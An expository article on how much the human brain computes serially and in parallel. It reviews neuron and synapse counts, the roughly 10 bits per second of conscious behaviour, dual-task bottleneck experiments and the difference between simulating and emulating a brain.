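# Serial and Parallel Computation in the Human Brain: Throughput Estimates and What They Mean for Brain Emulation

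## Decide what is being counted

The human brain contains tens of billions of neurons that work at the same time, but people seem to think one thing after another, slowly enough to talk about it. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to quantify both. Some estimates concern the conscious stream, meaning the sequence of thoughts, perceptions and decisions that a person can report. Others concern the parallel process, meaning the simultaneous activity of the brain's neurons, most of which nobody can report.

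Researchers who hope to run a model of a particular brain need estimates of the brain's computing power to know how large a computer they need. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long used such estimates to judge how much computing power human-level performance takes. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because people use the same name for different quantities.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

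A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a body, branches called dendrites that take signals in, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals out. The axon splits at its end, and each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a thin gap.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how neurons signal to each other. Pumps in a neuron's membrane maintain a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell, and incoming signals raise or lower it. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse is called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of a chemical that crosses the gap and shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of the shift is the synapse's weight. Weights change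 with activity, and much of learning consists of these changes. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second.

The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual figure of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same method, places the average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, although the lower count came from Lent's own group. The dispute hardly matters here because the highest and lowest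 estimates differ by a factor of only about 1.6, and the other two figures are far less certain than that.

The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* provides a rough check. It reported some 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, and a million such pieces would hold 1.5 × 10^14. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* puts about 16,000 neurons in the same piece, which works out to more than 9,000 synapses per neuron. Such a ratio should be applied only to the region where it was measured. Most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum, each with only a handful of incoming connections, so multiplying the cortical ratio by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 8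 × 10^14 synapses, about five times the estimate from volume.

Firing rates are even less certain. Neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second for a while, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power took 100 as the average. Carlsmith considers that much too high and uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of the energy that spikes require. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

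Electrodes tend to give higher values. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.93 spikes per second in 29 epilepsy patients with implants in and around the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. But such an average excludes cells that stay silent, and nearly half of the 2,286 "neurons" were multi-units, signals that can mix the spikes of several cells, so the figure is probably high for the brain as a whole. It is safe to assume an average of a few spikes per second or fewer, but not an average of 100.

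### Bits and operations

A bit is a unit of uncertainty removed. A message that could have been any of *n* equally likely things carries log₂ *n* bits, so the result of a coin toss carries one bit and a choice among 32 options carries five. If some possibilities are more likely than others, the average is lower. A system's information rate is the number of bits it outputs per second.

An operation is a step of work inside the system. For computers, the usual unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second.

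A computer's output rate in bits per second can differ greatly from the number of operations it performs per second. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo puts the speed of a personal computer at about 10 billion elementary operations per second. A chess program running at that speed for ten seconds performs 100 billion operations. If it is choosing among 32 legal moves, its move carries at most 5 bits, which is half a bit per second. A program that picks a legal move at random also delivers 5 bits, with almost no computation, but it loses. The output rate therefore doesn't measure how much computation went into a move. A cable can even pass billions of bits per second without doing any arithmetic.

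Estimates for people are similarly lopsided, at roughly 10 bits per second for conscious behaviour and something like 10^15 FLOP/s for a computer that could match the whole brain. Dividing the second by the first gives 10^14 operations per bit, which does not measure the share of thinking that happens unconsciously.

Some authors also use bits per second for traffic inside the brain. John von Neumann, for example, multiplied 14 impressions per second by 10^10 nerve cells and got about 10^11 bits per second, which does not measure how fast a person can speak or decide. A FLOP/s figure for the brain estimates how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, and does not imply that neurons do arithmetic. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to working out how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge like an old steel one. A builder can learn that 100,000 bricks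 are enough, and that fewer might be, but it has no clear meaning to say that the steel bridge is "equivalent" to some number of bricks.

### Serial and parallel work

In serial computation, steps run one after another, and each step can use the result of the one before. In parallel computation, many steps run at once on different parts of the problem.

Von Neumann made the classic argument that the brain must be parallel in *The Computer and the Brain*, lectures published posthumously in 1958. A neuron takes about a hundredth of a second per action, including the time it needs to recover after a spike. The vacuum tubes and transistors of the day took a millionth of a second or less, so they were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But neurons needed 10^8 to 10^9 times less space and power. For the same volume or energy, a brain could therefore have enough extra parts to perform about 10^4 times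 as many actions per second, even though each part was slower. Slow, small, low-power parts are thus best used in large numbers at the same time, while fast, bulky parts are best used in small numbers and in succession. This fits his counts, which *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) gives as 10^10 neurons in the brain and some 10^4 components in a machine.

Timing strengthens this argument, which so far has been about efficiency. Luo's example in Nautilus is a professional tennis player who returns a serve of up to 160 miles per hour within a few hundred milliseconds. The fastest transmission across a synapse lasts about one millisecond, so in 300 milliseconds a signal can cross at most 300 synapses in a row between eye and racket. At a more ordinary 5 milliseconds per step, it can cross 60. A processor running 10 billion steps per second completes 3 billion in the same time. Sixty elementary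 steps done one at a time would be far too few to track a ball, choose a spot on the court and position an arm. The player succeeds because each step involves many cells working in parallel. Many retinal cells respond together, separate circuits extract the ball's position, direction and speed simultaneously, and the motor cortex sends commands to legs, trunk and arm at once.

Luo notes that a neuron performs at most about 1,000 basic operations per second and that the brain is in this sense 10 million times slower than a computer. This popular comparison is fair for the speed of a single step, but it is misleading as a measure of total work because it leaves out the number of neurons taking that step.

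The brain uses some of its parallelism to improve precision. A single neuron's signal is accurate to about 1 part in 100. Averaging signals reduces random error by the square root of their number, so a neuron that pools 100 inputs carrying the same information can reach about 1 part in 1,000 if their errors are independent. A count of the brain's operations therefore includes a good deal of repeated work.

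Von Neumann cautioned that serial and parallel work are not freely interchangeable, a point later estimates often skip. A step that needs the result of another step has to wait for it, however many processors are available. A serial machine doing a parallel job needs extra memory to store early results while it works through the rest. His description of machines is dated, since modern computers run many processors in parallel, but his point about the brain rests on the speed of neurons, which has not changed.

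### Three meanings of "dominate"

People often say that unconscious processing dominates thought, or that the slow conscious stream does. "Dominates" can mean any of three things, and each has its own test.

- Which process performs most of the operations? Count them.
- Which process decides the outcome? Change one, leave the others alone, and see whether the result changes.
- Which process sets the time a thought takes? Speed one up and see whether the whole gets faster.

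The chess program can give different answers depending on whether we count operations, time or influence on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 processors score possible moves for one second, and a single old processor then takes nine seconds to read the scores one at a time and play the move with the highest. The 1,000 processors do practically all of the operations, but the old processor takes nine tenths of the time, so even infinitely fast scoring would save only one second in ten. Both stages affect the outcome. Every game changes if the old processor picks the lowest score instead, but the games also change if the scores are altered and the rule stays the same, because the old processor can choose only from what it receives. We can't say which stage determines the outcome until we specify what to vary and what to hold fixed, and quite often the answer is both.

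A brain might have a similar arrangement, in which a narrow stage performs a tiny share of the operations but limits the overall speed. Experiments would have to show whether it does. The analogy is also imperfect because the old processor is a separate device, whereas neurons produce the conscious stream, so any count for the whole brain already includes it. Estimating the stream's share of the total requires first deciding which neural activity belongs to it.

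### Emulation and simulation

The last thing to settle is what a computer model of a brain has to reproduce. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes simulation from emulation, and the field still uses this distinction. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results and has only some of the original's relevant properties. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at a chosen level of detail, and so has all the relevant properties.

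They also define simulation and emulation formally. A system's state *x* changes with the input *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. The model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. A simulation is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Most simulations do not meet this condition.

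Under a strict reading of the definition, a brain could not be emulated. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the model no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains are noisy and still have meaningful states. If the model's errors are smaller than the noise, its behaviour is in practice indistinguishable from something the original might have done. That standard seems reasonable, though it doesn't settle which properties are relevant. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the stored bits and the rules for changing them, and ignores the voltages in the circuits. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be ignored in the same way.

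*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the same causal trace as the person, or report that there was none.

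Carlsmith estimates the computing power sufficient to perform the brain's tasks by any internal process, a standard that a simulation could meet. An emulation of a particular person must also preserve the internal process of that person's brain, which may take far more computing power, so an estimate for one should not be used for the other.

The estimate starts with the information rate of conscious behaviour and the evidence on whether conscious thought really runs one step at a time. It then turns to what the brain does without awareness and roughly how many operations its neurons and synapses perform. With these results, one can divide the work between the two processes, and only then size the hardware for an emulation or forecast human-level AI.

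## Measure the information rate of conscious behaviour

The best-known estimate of the information rate of conscious behaviour is about 10 bits per second. It comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review in *Neuron* that converts existing data into bits per second. The data include typing speeds, contest records, video game statistics and laboratory results going back to the 1950s. The conversions require only simple arithmetic, so anyone can check them, and some of the published numbers change when recalculated.

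### The procedure

1. Choose a task with a clear criterion of success, such as copying a text.
2. List the actions that count as different under that criterion.
3. Estimate how probable each action is, and compute the entropy.
4. Subtract the part that is due to errors.
5. Divide by the time taken.

The entropy in step 3 is *H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*ᵢ) log₂ *p*(*a*ᵢ), where the sum runs over the set *A* of possible actions and *p*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability of the *i*-th action. *H*(*A*) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do. If there are *n* equally likely actions, it equals log₂ *n*.

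Step 4 turns the entropy into mutual information, *I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*). The context, *C*, is the task (for a typist, the manuscript) and everything the person has done so far. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when the context is known. It equals −Σ *p*(*a*,*c*) log₂ *p*(*a*|*c*), where *p*(*a*,*c*) is the probability that action *a* and context *c* occur together, and *p*(*a*|*c*) is the probability of *a* given *c*. If the person never makes a mistake, the context predicts every action, so *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero and *I* equals *H*(*A*).

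Errors can reduce the information rate by a larger proportion than the proportion of responses that are wrong. Suppose someone presses one of four equally likely keys twice a second and gets 90% right, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other three keys. *H*(*A*) is 2 bits and *H*(*A*|*C*) is 0.63 bits, so each press carries 1.37 bits. The rate is 2.7 bits per second, almost a third less than the 4 bits per second without errors. Multiplying 4 by the proportion of correct presses gives 3.6, which is too high.

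Taken literally, the formula overstates the information rate when one action helps to predict the next. In typing, it counts letters that anyone could have guessed from the text so far, because *C* includes the past actions but the first term doesn't account for them. *H*(*A*) should therefore be the uncertainty of an observer who has seen the past actions but not the manuscript. Zheng and Meister calculate it this way for typing, though their formula doesn't show it.

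### Three worked examples

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit of information given the preceding text, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister expresses the same rate as the roughly 1,000 different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The 168,000 volunteers who supplied the typing data averaged only 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about 4 bits per second.

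An estimate of typing's information rate has to take the typing speed and the letter probabilities from the same material. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 4.7 bits per letter if all 26 letters are equally likely, against 1.0 to 1.5 for real English. The usual mistake is to base the bits per keystroke on the number of keys. Ten keystrokes per second at 4.7 bits each would make 47 bits per second, but no typist achieves that, because experts slow down drastically when they have to type random letters.

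The second example separates perception from movement. In 2023 Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent looking at it first. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65 (the preprint of the review misprints the exponent as 16). Identifying one arrangement therefore takes about 65 bits, which Cherry took in at 11.8 bits per second. He carried out the solution in the remaining 7.3 seconds, at about 9 bits per second. If finger speed were the main limit, he should have taken in the arrangement at a much higher rate than he carried out the solution, but the two rates were similar. Dividing the 65 bits by the full 12.78 seconds gives only 5 bits per second, so an estimate has to state which phase it covers.

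Short-term memory does not seem to have limited Cherry's rate, because a card memoriser who had to remember an order for minutes rather than several seconds was no slower. This record holder looked through a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order correctly, starting five minutes after the deck first appeared. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226, so the rate during inspection was 17.7 bits per second. Treating every card as a fresh choice among 52 would give 296 bits, or 23 bits per second, which is too high because no card appears twice.

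Memorising random binary digits avoids such complications because each digit carries exactly one bit. The record is 1,467 digits after five minutes of study, or 4.9 bits per second.

### Reaction times and aimed movements

Psychologists began to make such measurements soon after Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948. In 1952 W. E. Hick had people press the matching key when one of two to ten lamps lit up in random order. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later Ray Hyman plotted reaction time against bits and found a straight line. Zheng and Meister estimate about 5 bits per second from these two studies, and report that later experiments gave rates between a few and ten bits per second.

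Paul Fitts did the same for movement in 1954. He trained people to move the forearm back and forth between two targets as fast as they could, in four versions of the task. He expressed the difficulty of one movement as log₂(2*D*/*W*) bits, where *D* is the distance between the targets and *W* their width. For example, a movement between targets 16 centimetres apart and 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of 4 bits. In bursts of about 20 seconds, practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four versions.

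*Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on human-computer interaction, describes both laws as adding a fixed amount of time for each additional bit of difficulty. In the experiments of *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to a sequence of stimuli, and each additional bit added 32 milliseconds to the reaction time. The inverse of that slope is 31 bits per second, but everyone in the study delivered information more slowly than that, because every response also includes a fixed time for seeing the stimulus and moving the hand. The information rate is the number of bits divided by the total response time, so someone who takes 600 milliseconds over a 3-bit choice delivers 5 bits per second.

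A second problem in the same experiments was that reaction times varied with the wider pattern of the sequence, even when every stimulus carried the same amount of information. People evidently form expectations that differ from the true probabilities, so an experimenter's calculation only approximates the number of bits a subject has to process.

### What "about 10" can mean

The review's own table covers a tenfold range:

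| Task | Measured over | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions (Hick, Hyman) | minutes | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | minutes | about 7 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional players | minutes | 10 |
| Aimed movements (Fitts) | about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded cube solving | 12.78 seconds | 11.8 |
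| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Memorising a card deck | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second | 30–50 |

The three highest entries are also the least reliable. The speech figure multiplies the information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second, and still includes much of the predictability that the typing figure removes. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives the same 39 bits per second at the level of speech sounds but only about 13 at the level of words. The method used for typing also gives 13 bits per second for a talk at 160 words a minute.

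For reading, Zheng and Meister divide the 7 to 9 letters a reader takes in at a glance by the glance's duration of 200 to 250 milliseconds. That implies 340 to 540 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or 20 bits per second at 1 bit per character.

The figure for objects rests on a 1956 study by George Sziklai in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one, most recognised two, and one person recognised three. Sziklai treated each recognition as a choice among 1,000 nouns. The review puts such a choice at 20 bits, but log₂ 1,000 is about 10. At 10 bits each, the published average of 40 bits per second requires counting two objects per flash. Another reason I would trust this figure less than the others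 is that it uses the time the drawings were visible rather than the time people took to recognise and name them.

The lower entries in the table also need checking. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister count 4 orientations times 9 positions for a piece and a top speed of 3 to 4 pieces per second. Thirty-six equally likely placements carry 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second at most. Multiplying 36 by the speed before taking the logarithm gives their figure of 7, but this is a mistake because the speed multiplies the bits, not the number of options. StarCraft is listed at 10 bits per second in the table and 16.7 in the appendix, where Zheng and Meister assign 1 bit to each of 1,000 actions per minute because nobody had measured how predictable the actions are.

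With these corrections, most of the tasks that last longer than a few seconds fall between 5 and 20 bits per second. "About 10" is a fair summary of that range, but it is precise to only one significant figure. Using 50 as a cautious upper limit wouldn't change any argument that depends on orders of magnitude. The estimate of 10 describes skilled people, often champions, working near their limit on tasks with countable outcomes. It isn't an average over a day, and it leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming, where distinct actions are hard to list. It also doesn't show that thoughts come one at a time, since two simultaneous tasks at 5 bits per second each would give the same total.

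### Sensory input and the ratio of 10^8

Zheng and Meister compare this output with what the eye takes in. A cone, a light-sensitive cell used in daylight, has a voltage range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, and its signal can change about 20 times per second. The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the capacity of such a channel as *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so *S*/*N* is 100², and the capacity is 20 × 13.3, or roughly 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of 1.6 gigabits per second.

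The optic nerve carries less, at most 100 megabits per second. It has about a million fibres, which strong stimuli can drive at 50 spikes per second, and each spike carries about 2 bits.

Zheng and Meister divide the information rate at the cones, rounded to 10^9 bits per second, by behaviour's 10 bits per second to get 10^8, which they call the sifting number. They then ask why such a slow output needs so many neurons. The ratio depends heavily on where one measures the input. It is 10^7 if one uses their own figure for the optic nerve. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pig retinas that, scaled up to the human eye, suggest 10^7 bits per second in the nerve, which would lower the ratio to 10^6.

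Part of the difference arises because the cone figure is a capacity, calculated as if every cone received the most informative signal possible, independently of its neighbours. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light, so much of what they send is repetition. Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, describes the reduction from 10^9 bits per second in the light-sensitive cells to 10^7 in the optic nerve as compression rather than deletion. On that account, a factor of 100 in the sifting number is mostly repetition that the retina removes, and the main selection happens later, in the brain.

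The ratio also compares two rates that are counted by different rules. The typist's rate includes only differences that change the text, while the cones' rate includes every distinguishable change in voltage, whether or not it matters to any task. The ratio therefore illustrates well how much the brain leaves out of any one action, but it is a poor basis for further calculation.

### Where "11 million versus 40" comes from

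Popular books and talks often claim that the brain takes in 11 million bits per second and that consciousness handles only 40 or 50. Xie and Alanwar trace these numbers to a 1980s table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, which the Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders popularized in *The User Illusion*. In the table, the eyes deliver 10 million bits per second, the skin 1 million, the ears and the nose 100,000 each, and the tongue 1,000, for a total of about 11.2 million. Zimmermann put the maximum for conscious processing at about 40 bits per second.

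The visual figure agrees with the later estimate from guinea pigs. The others are less certain. Zimmermann's figure for touch is still the only one for the whole body, and his figure for hearing is more than ten times the 1950s estimates of about 8,000 bits per second. His 40 bits per second for consciousness is near the upper end of the range of measurements above.

Other versions of the comparison depart further from the original figures. *A Quantum Logic of Down Below* quotes the philosopher John Gray, who puts the input at 14 million bits and the amount reaching consciousness at about 18. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) compares 10^11 events per second with 40 to 60 bits and finds a gap of nine orders of magnitude, but the events are nerve firings, so the comparison mixes two units. A more common error is to treat the 11 million figure as the speed of unconscious thought. It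 is an estimate of what the sense organs deliver, not of what the brain then does with it.

### Balance, posture and other movements

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised the most serious objection to the estimate of 10 bits per second in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, published in Nature Neuroscience in July 2025. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister left out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

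Zheng and Meister's review, published before the Comment, partly answers it. Their measure counts only differences that matter to the task, so it deliberately excludes the muscle activity behind a keystroke. They also concede much of the Comment's point by distinguishing an "outer brain", which handles many fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which works with the few bits needed to choose an action.

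They do address unconscious processing directly, but mainly as a form of learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes see edges within about 40 of the usual 180 degrees, and their visual cortex partly rewires itself to match. Even a perfect adjustment to the new range would take only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This suggests that a brain can take in a lot of visual experience and keep very little information from it. But the example doesn't cover a stumble, where the brain uses information for a fraction of a second and doesn't need to keep it.

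Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture as they move takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 major joints, 10 positions for each and 10 samples per second. This repeats the mistake of counting keys, because joints move together and a posture is easy to predict from the one a tenth of a second earlier. The result also depends on the grid, because using 20 positions per joint would add another 140 bits per second for the same movement. Zheng and Meister insist on a task for this reason, since a task determines which differences count as signal and which as noise. But the rate then depends on the choice of task. A pianist's small variations in timing and force are noise if the task is to play the right notes, but they become signal and raise the rate if the task is to play expressively.

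Control theory provides a count that does not depend on a grid. By its Data Rate Theorem, a controller can stabilise an unstable system only if it receives information at some minimum rate. If a small deviation grows as *e* to the power *λt*, the minimum is *λ*/ln 2 bits per second. A standing person is roughly a weight on a rigid rod, one metre above the ankles. Then *λ* is the square root of 9.8, about 3.1 per second, and the minimum is about 4.5 bits per second to prevent falling forwards or backwards, plus another 4.5 to prevent falling sideways.

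The minimum for a rod, nine bits per second, is surprisingly low. But people have many joints and noisy muscles, move over uneven ground, and need to do more than avoid falling over. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) extends the approach to noisy and nonlinear systems and gives the minimum information rate for a chosen level of performance, though its examples are physical models such as a drifting particle. The method could be applied to recordings of people walking or tripping to quantify the information rate of the movement control that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski describe.

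The nearest thing to a measurement in Zheng and Meister's review is their estimate for a reflex in flies. A tethered fly tries to turn with its surroundings when they appear to rotate, and from published recordings of this reflex they calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about a hundred times as much information about the same kind of stimulus. The estimate covers only one direction of turning, and a free-flying insect may do better, but it suggests that a fast reflex can have a low information rate.

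The objection is right about scope. Zheng and Meister write about "the information throughput of a human being", but their data support that only for deliberate tasks. No one has measured whether the body's other control processes add tens of bits per second or many thousands.

### A faster stream inside?

Work from 2026 mostly keeps the estimate of 10 bits per second but narrows what it covers. Xie and Alanwar apply it only to language, reading and deliberate choice. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, argues that it measures how fast a person updates high-level goals. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses the next turn a few times per second. Grip, finger position and correction by touch don't count as further choices, because they follow from practised routines, the spinal cord and the mechanics of the cube.

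Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from behaviour, so a person might have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that is never expressed. Many people feel that they do. For instance, they seem to see a whole scene in sharp detail, far faster than they could describe it. Zheng and Meister regard this impression of detail as an illusion. A person who fixes their gaze on one letter of a printed page can read only a few letters to either side, and the scene seems sharp everywhere because the eyes can move to any part of it.

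Reports of exceptional memory have not established a higher information rate either. In 1970 two researchers described a person who could apparently memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, a rate of nearly 100 bits per second, but no later study has supported this. An artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight needs a far lower rate. Even if he drew 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

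Brain implants could in principle test the idea, because they bypass the muscles. The ones in the review are slower than a good typist. One decodes intended handwriting at 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes intended speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. So far, the equipment may have limited their speed more than the mind has. Jiang adds that a faster decoder would not be enough, since it could also pick up words that a person had only read, considered or suppressed. Decoded words would count as expression only if the person recognised and confirmed them, and confirming them also takes time.

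## Test whether conscious thought runs one step at a time

A person who delivers 10 bits per second might do so in one stream or in several at once. To find out which, psychologists give people two simple tasks at almost the same moment and time each response. The second response is nearly always delayed, which suggests that people can't make both decisions at once. Some people lose most of the delay with practice, and psychologists disagree about what that means.

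### The psychological refractory period

In 1931 Telford found that people respond more slowly to a second signal if it closely follows the first. Telford named this the psychological refractory period, after the brief period following a spike when a neuron does not respond to ordinary stimulation. The comparison is loose, because people do respond to the second signal, just later.

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews the experiments that followed. In a typical one, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards a letter appears, and the person presses the matching key. The experimenter varies the interval between tone and letter, for example from 50 milliseconds to a second, and asks for both responses as fast as possible, with priority for the first. As the interval shrinks, the reaction time to the tone often stays about the same,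 but the reaction time to the letter rises, in many experiments by almost a millisecond for each millisecond cut from the interval, as if some part of the letter task could not begin until a fixed time after the tone.

The delay can be as long as a simple reaction. *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston, 1999) reports a delay of 353 milliseconds in the first session of an experiment. The delay also occurs when one stimulus is visual and the other is a sound, and when one response uses the voice and the other a foot, so a clash between two eye or finger movements can't be the general cause. Surprise isn't the cause either, at least when people have to choose between responses, because the delay remains when the interval between the stimuli never changes and mostly disappears when people can ignore the first stimulus.

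### Find where the queue forms

Suppose each task has three stages: perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and making it. Call their durations *P*, *C* and *M*, with a subscript for the first or second task, and let *t* be the interval between the stimuli. If people can choose only one response at a time but can overlap everything else, the second reaction time is

*RT*₂ = max(*P*₂, *P*₁ + *C*₁ − *t*) + *C*₂ + *M*₂

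The first term is the time until the second choice can start. It is the time needed to perceive the second stimulus or the time until the first choice ends, whichever is longer.

In an invented example, perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100 in both tasks, so either task alone takes 350 milliseconds. If the second stimulus comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the second choice has to wait until the first ends, 200 milliseconds after the second stimulus appears. The second response then takes 200 + 150 + 100 = 450 milliseconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds. The delay is 150 milliseconds if the stimuli appear together, and there is no delay if they are at least 150 milliseconds apart.

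The formula also predicts what happens when an experimenter prolongs one stage. Pashler compares the situation to a bank with a single teller. The next customer waits longer if the one at the window dawdles, but not if that customer counts the money after leaving the window. A customer who is still waiting in line can fill in a deposit slip slowly without being served any later.

| Stage prolonged | Prediction at short intervals | Result |
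|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first response, by adding options | Both responses slow down equally | Both slowed down |
| Making the first response, with three keypresses instead of one | The second response does not slow down | The first took 489 ms longer to complete, the second only 64 ms longer |
| Perceiving the second stimulus, by making it fainter | The waiting time absorbs the slowdown | The slowdown shrank at short intervals |
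| Choosing the second response, by shuffling the keys | The full slowdown appears at every interval | About 60 ms at every interval |

The last two rows are the best evidence of where the queue forms. If it formed at the movement stage, the wait would absorb the extra time needed for a harder choice in the second task, but it doesn't. If it formed at perception, a fainter second stimulus would add as much delay at short intervals as at long ones, but it doesn't. In another of Pashler's experiments, people responded to a tone while searching a briefly flashed display for a green T among green Os and red Ts. They were almost as accurate at finding the target when the tasks overlapped as when the tasks were separate, so people can evidently search a display while choosing a response to something else.

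The bottleneck also affects mental operations that are much closer to ordinary thinking than pressing a key is. Retrieving a memorised word, rotating a letter in the mind and comparing two boxes of nearly equal width all have to wait for the first task.

People choose one response at a time even when they don't have to swap one task's rules for another's. Pashler gave people runs of ten letters and a single rule for matching letters to keys. When they could see the next letter in advance, making the letters harder to see no longer slowed the run, but making the responses harder to choose slowed it as much as before.

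### A fixed limit, shared capacity or a strategy

These results show that people queue their choices, but not that they have to. On one account, the bottleneck is a fixed part of the mind's design. On another, people have a limited capacity that they can divide between tasks in any proportion. The usual instruction to prioritize the first task might lead them to give it all their capacity, which would produce the same results as a fixed bottleneck.

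Pashler therefore ran an experiment that gave both tasks equal priority, in which either stimulus could come first or both could come together. If people divided their capacity, they should have performed both tasks at once, each more slowly. Most participants instead finished one task and then the other, while the rest held back the first answer and gave both together. Pashler acknowledges that a single study can't rule out capacity sharing. But smooth trade-offs over minutes, as when a driver pays less attention to a conversation in heavy traffic, don't establish it either, because the driver could be switching between the two tasks.

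Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance*, proposed a third account. In their model, EPIC, people can apply separate sets of rules at the same time, even when choosing responses. The delay occurs because beginners have not yet turned the verbal instructions into practised rules, and because people deliberately postpone the second task to make sure the responses come in the right order. If this is correct, practice and different instructions should remove the delay.

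### What practice does to the delay

Meyer and Kieras tested this prediction with Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001). Participants said "one", "two" or "three" in response to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show the position of a circle on a screen. When they did both tasks in one trial, the tone and circle were presented at the same time. Participants could respond in either order and earned money for fast, correct responses.

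In the second session, the first with both tasks, doing them together slowed the spoken response by 121 milliseconds and the keypress by 46, compared with blocks of a single task. By the fifth session, the delays were 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero in the seven people whose data the researchers analysed. Each person had performed each task about 2,000 times by then.

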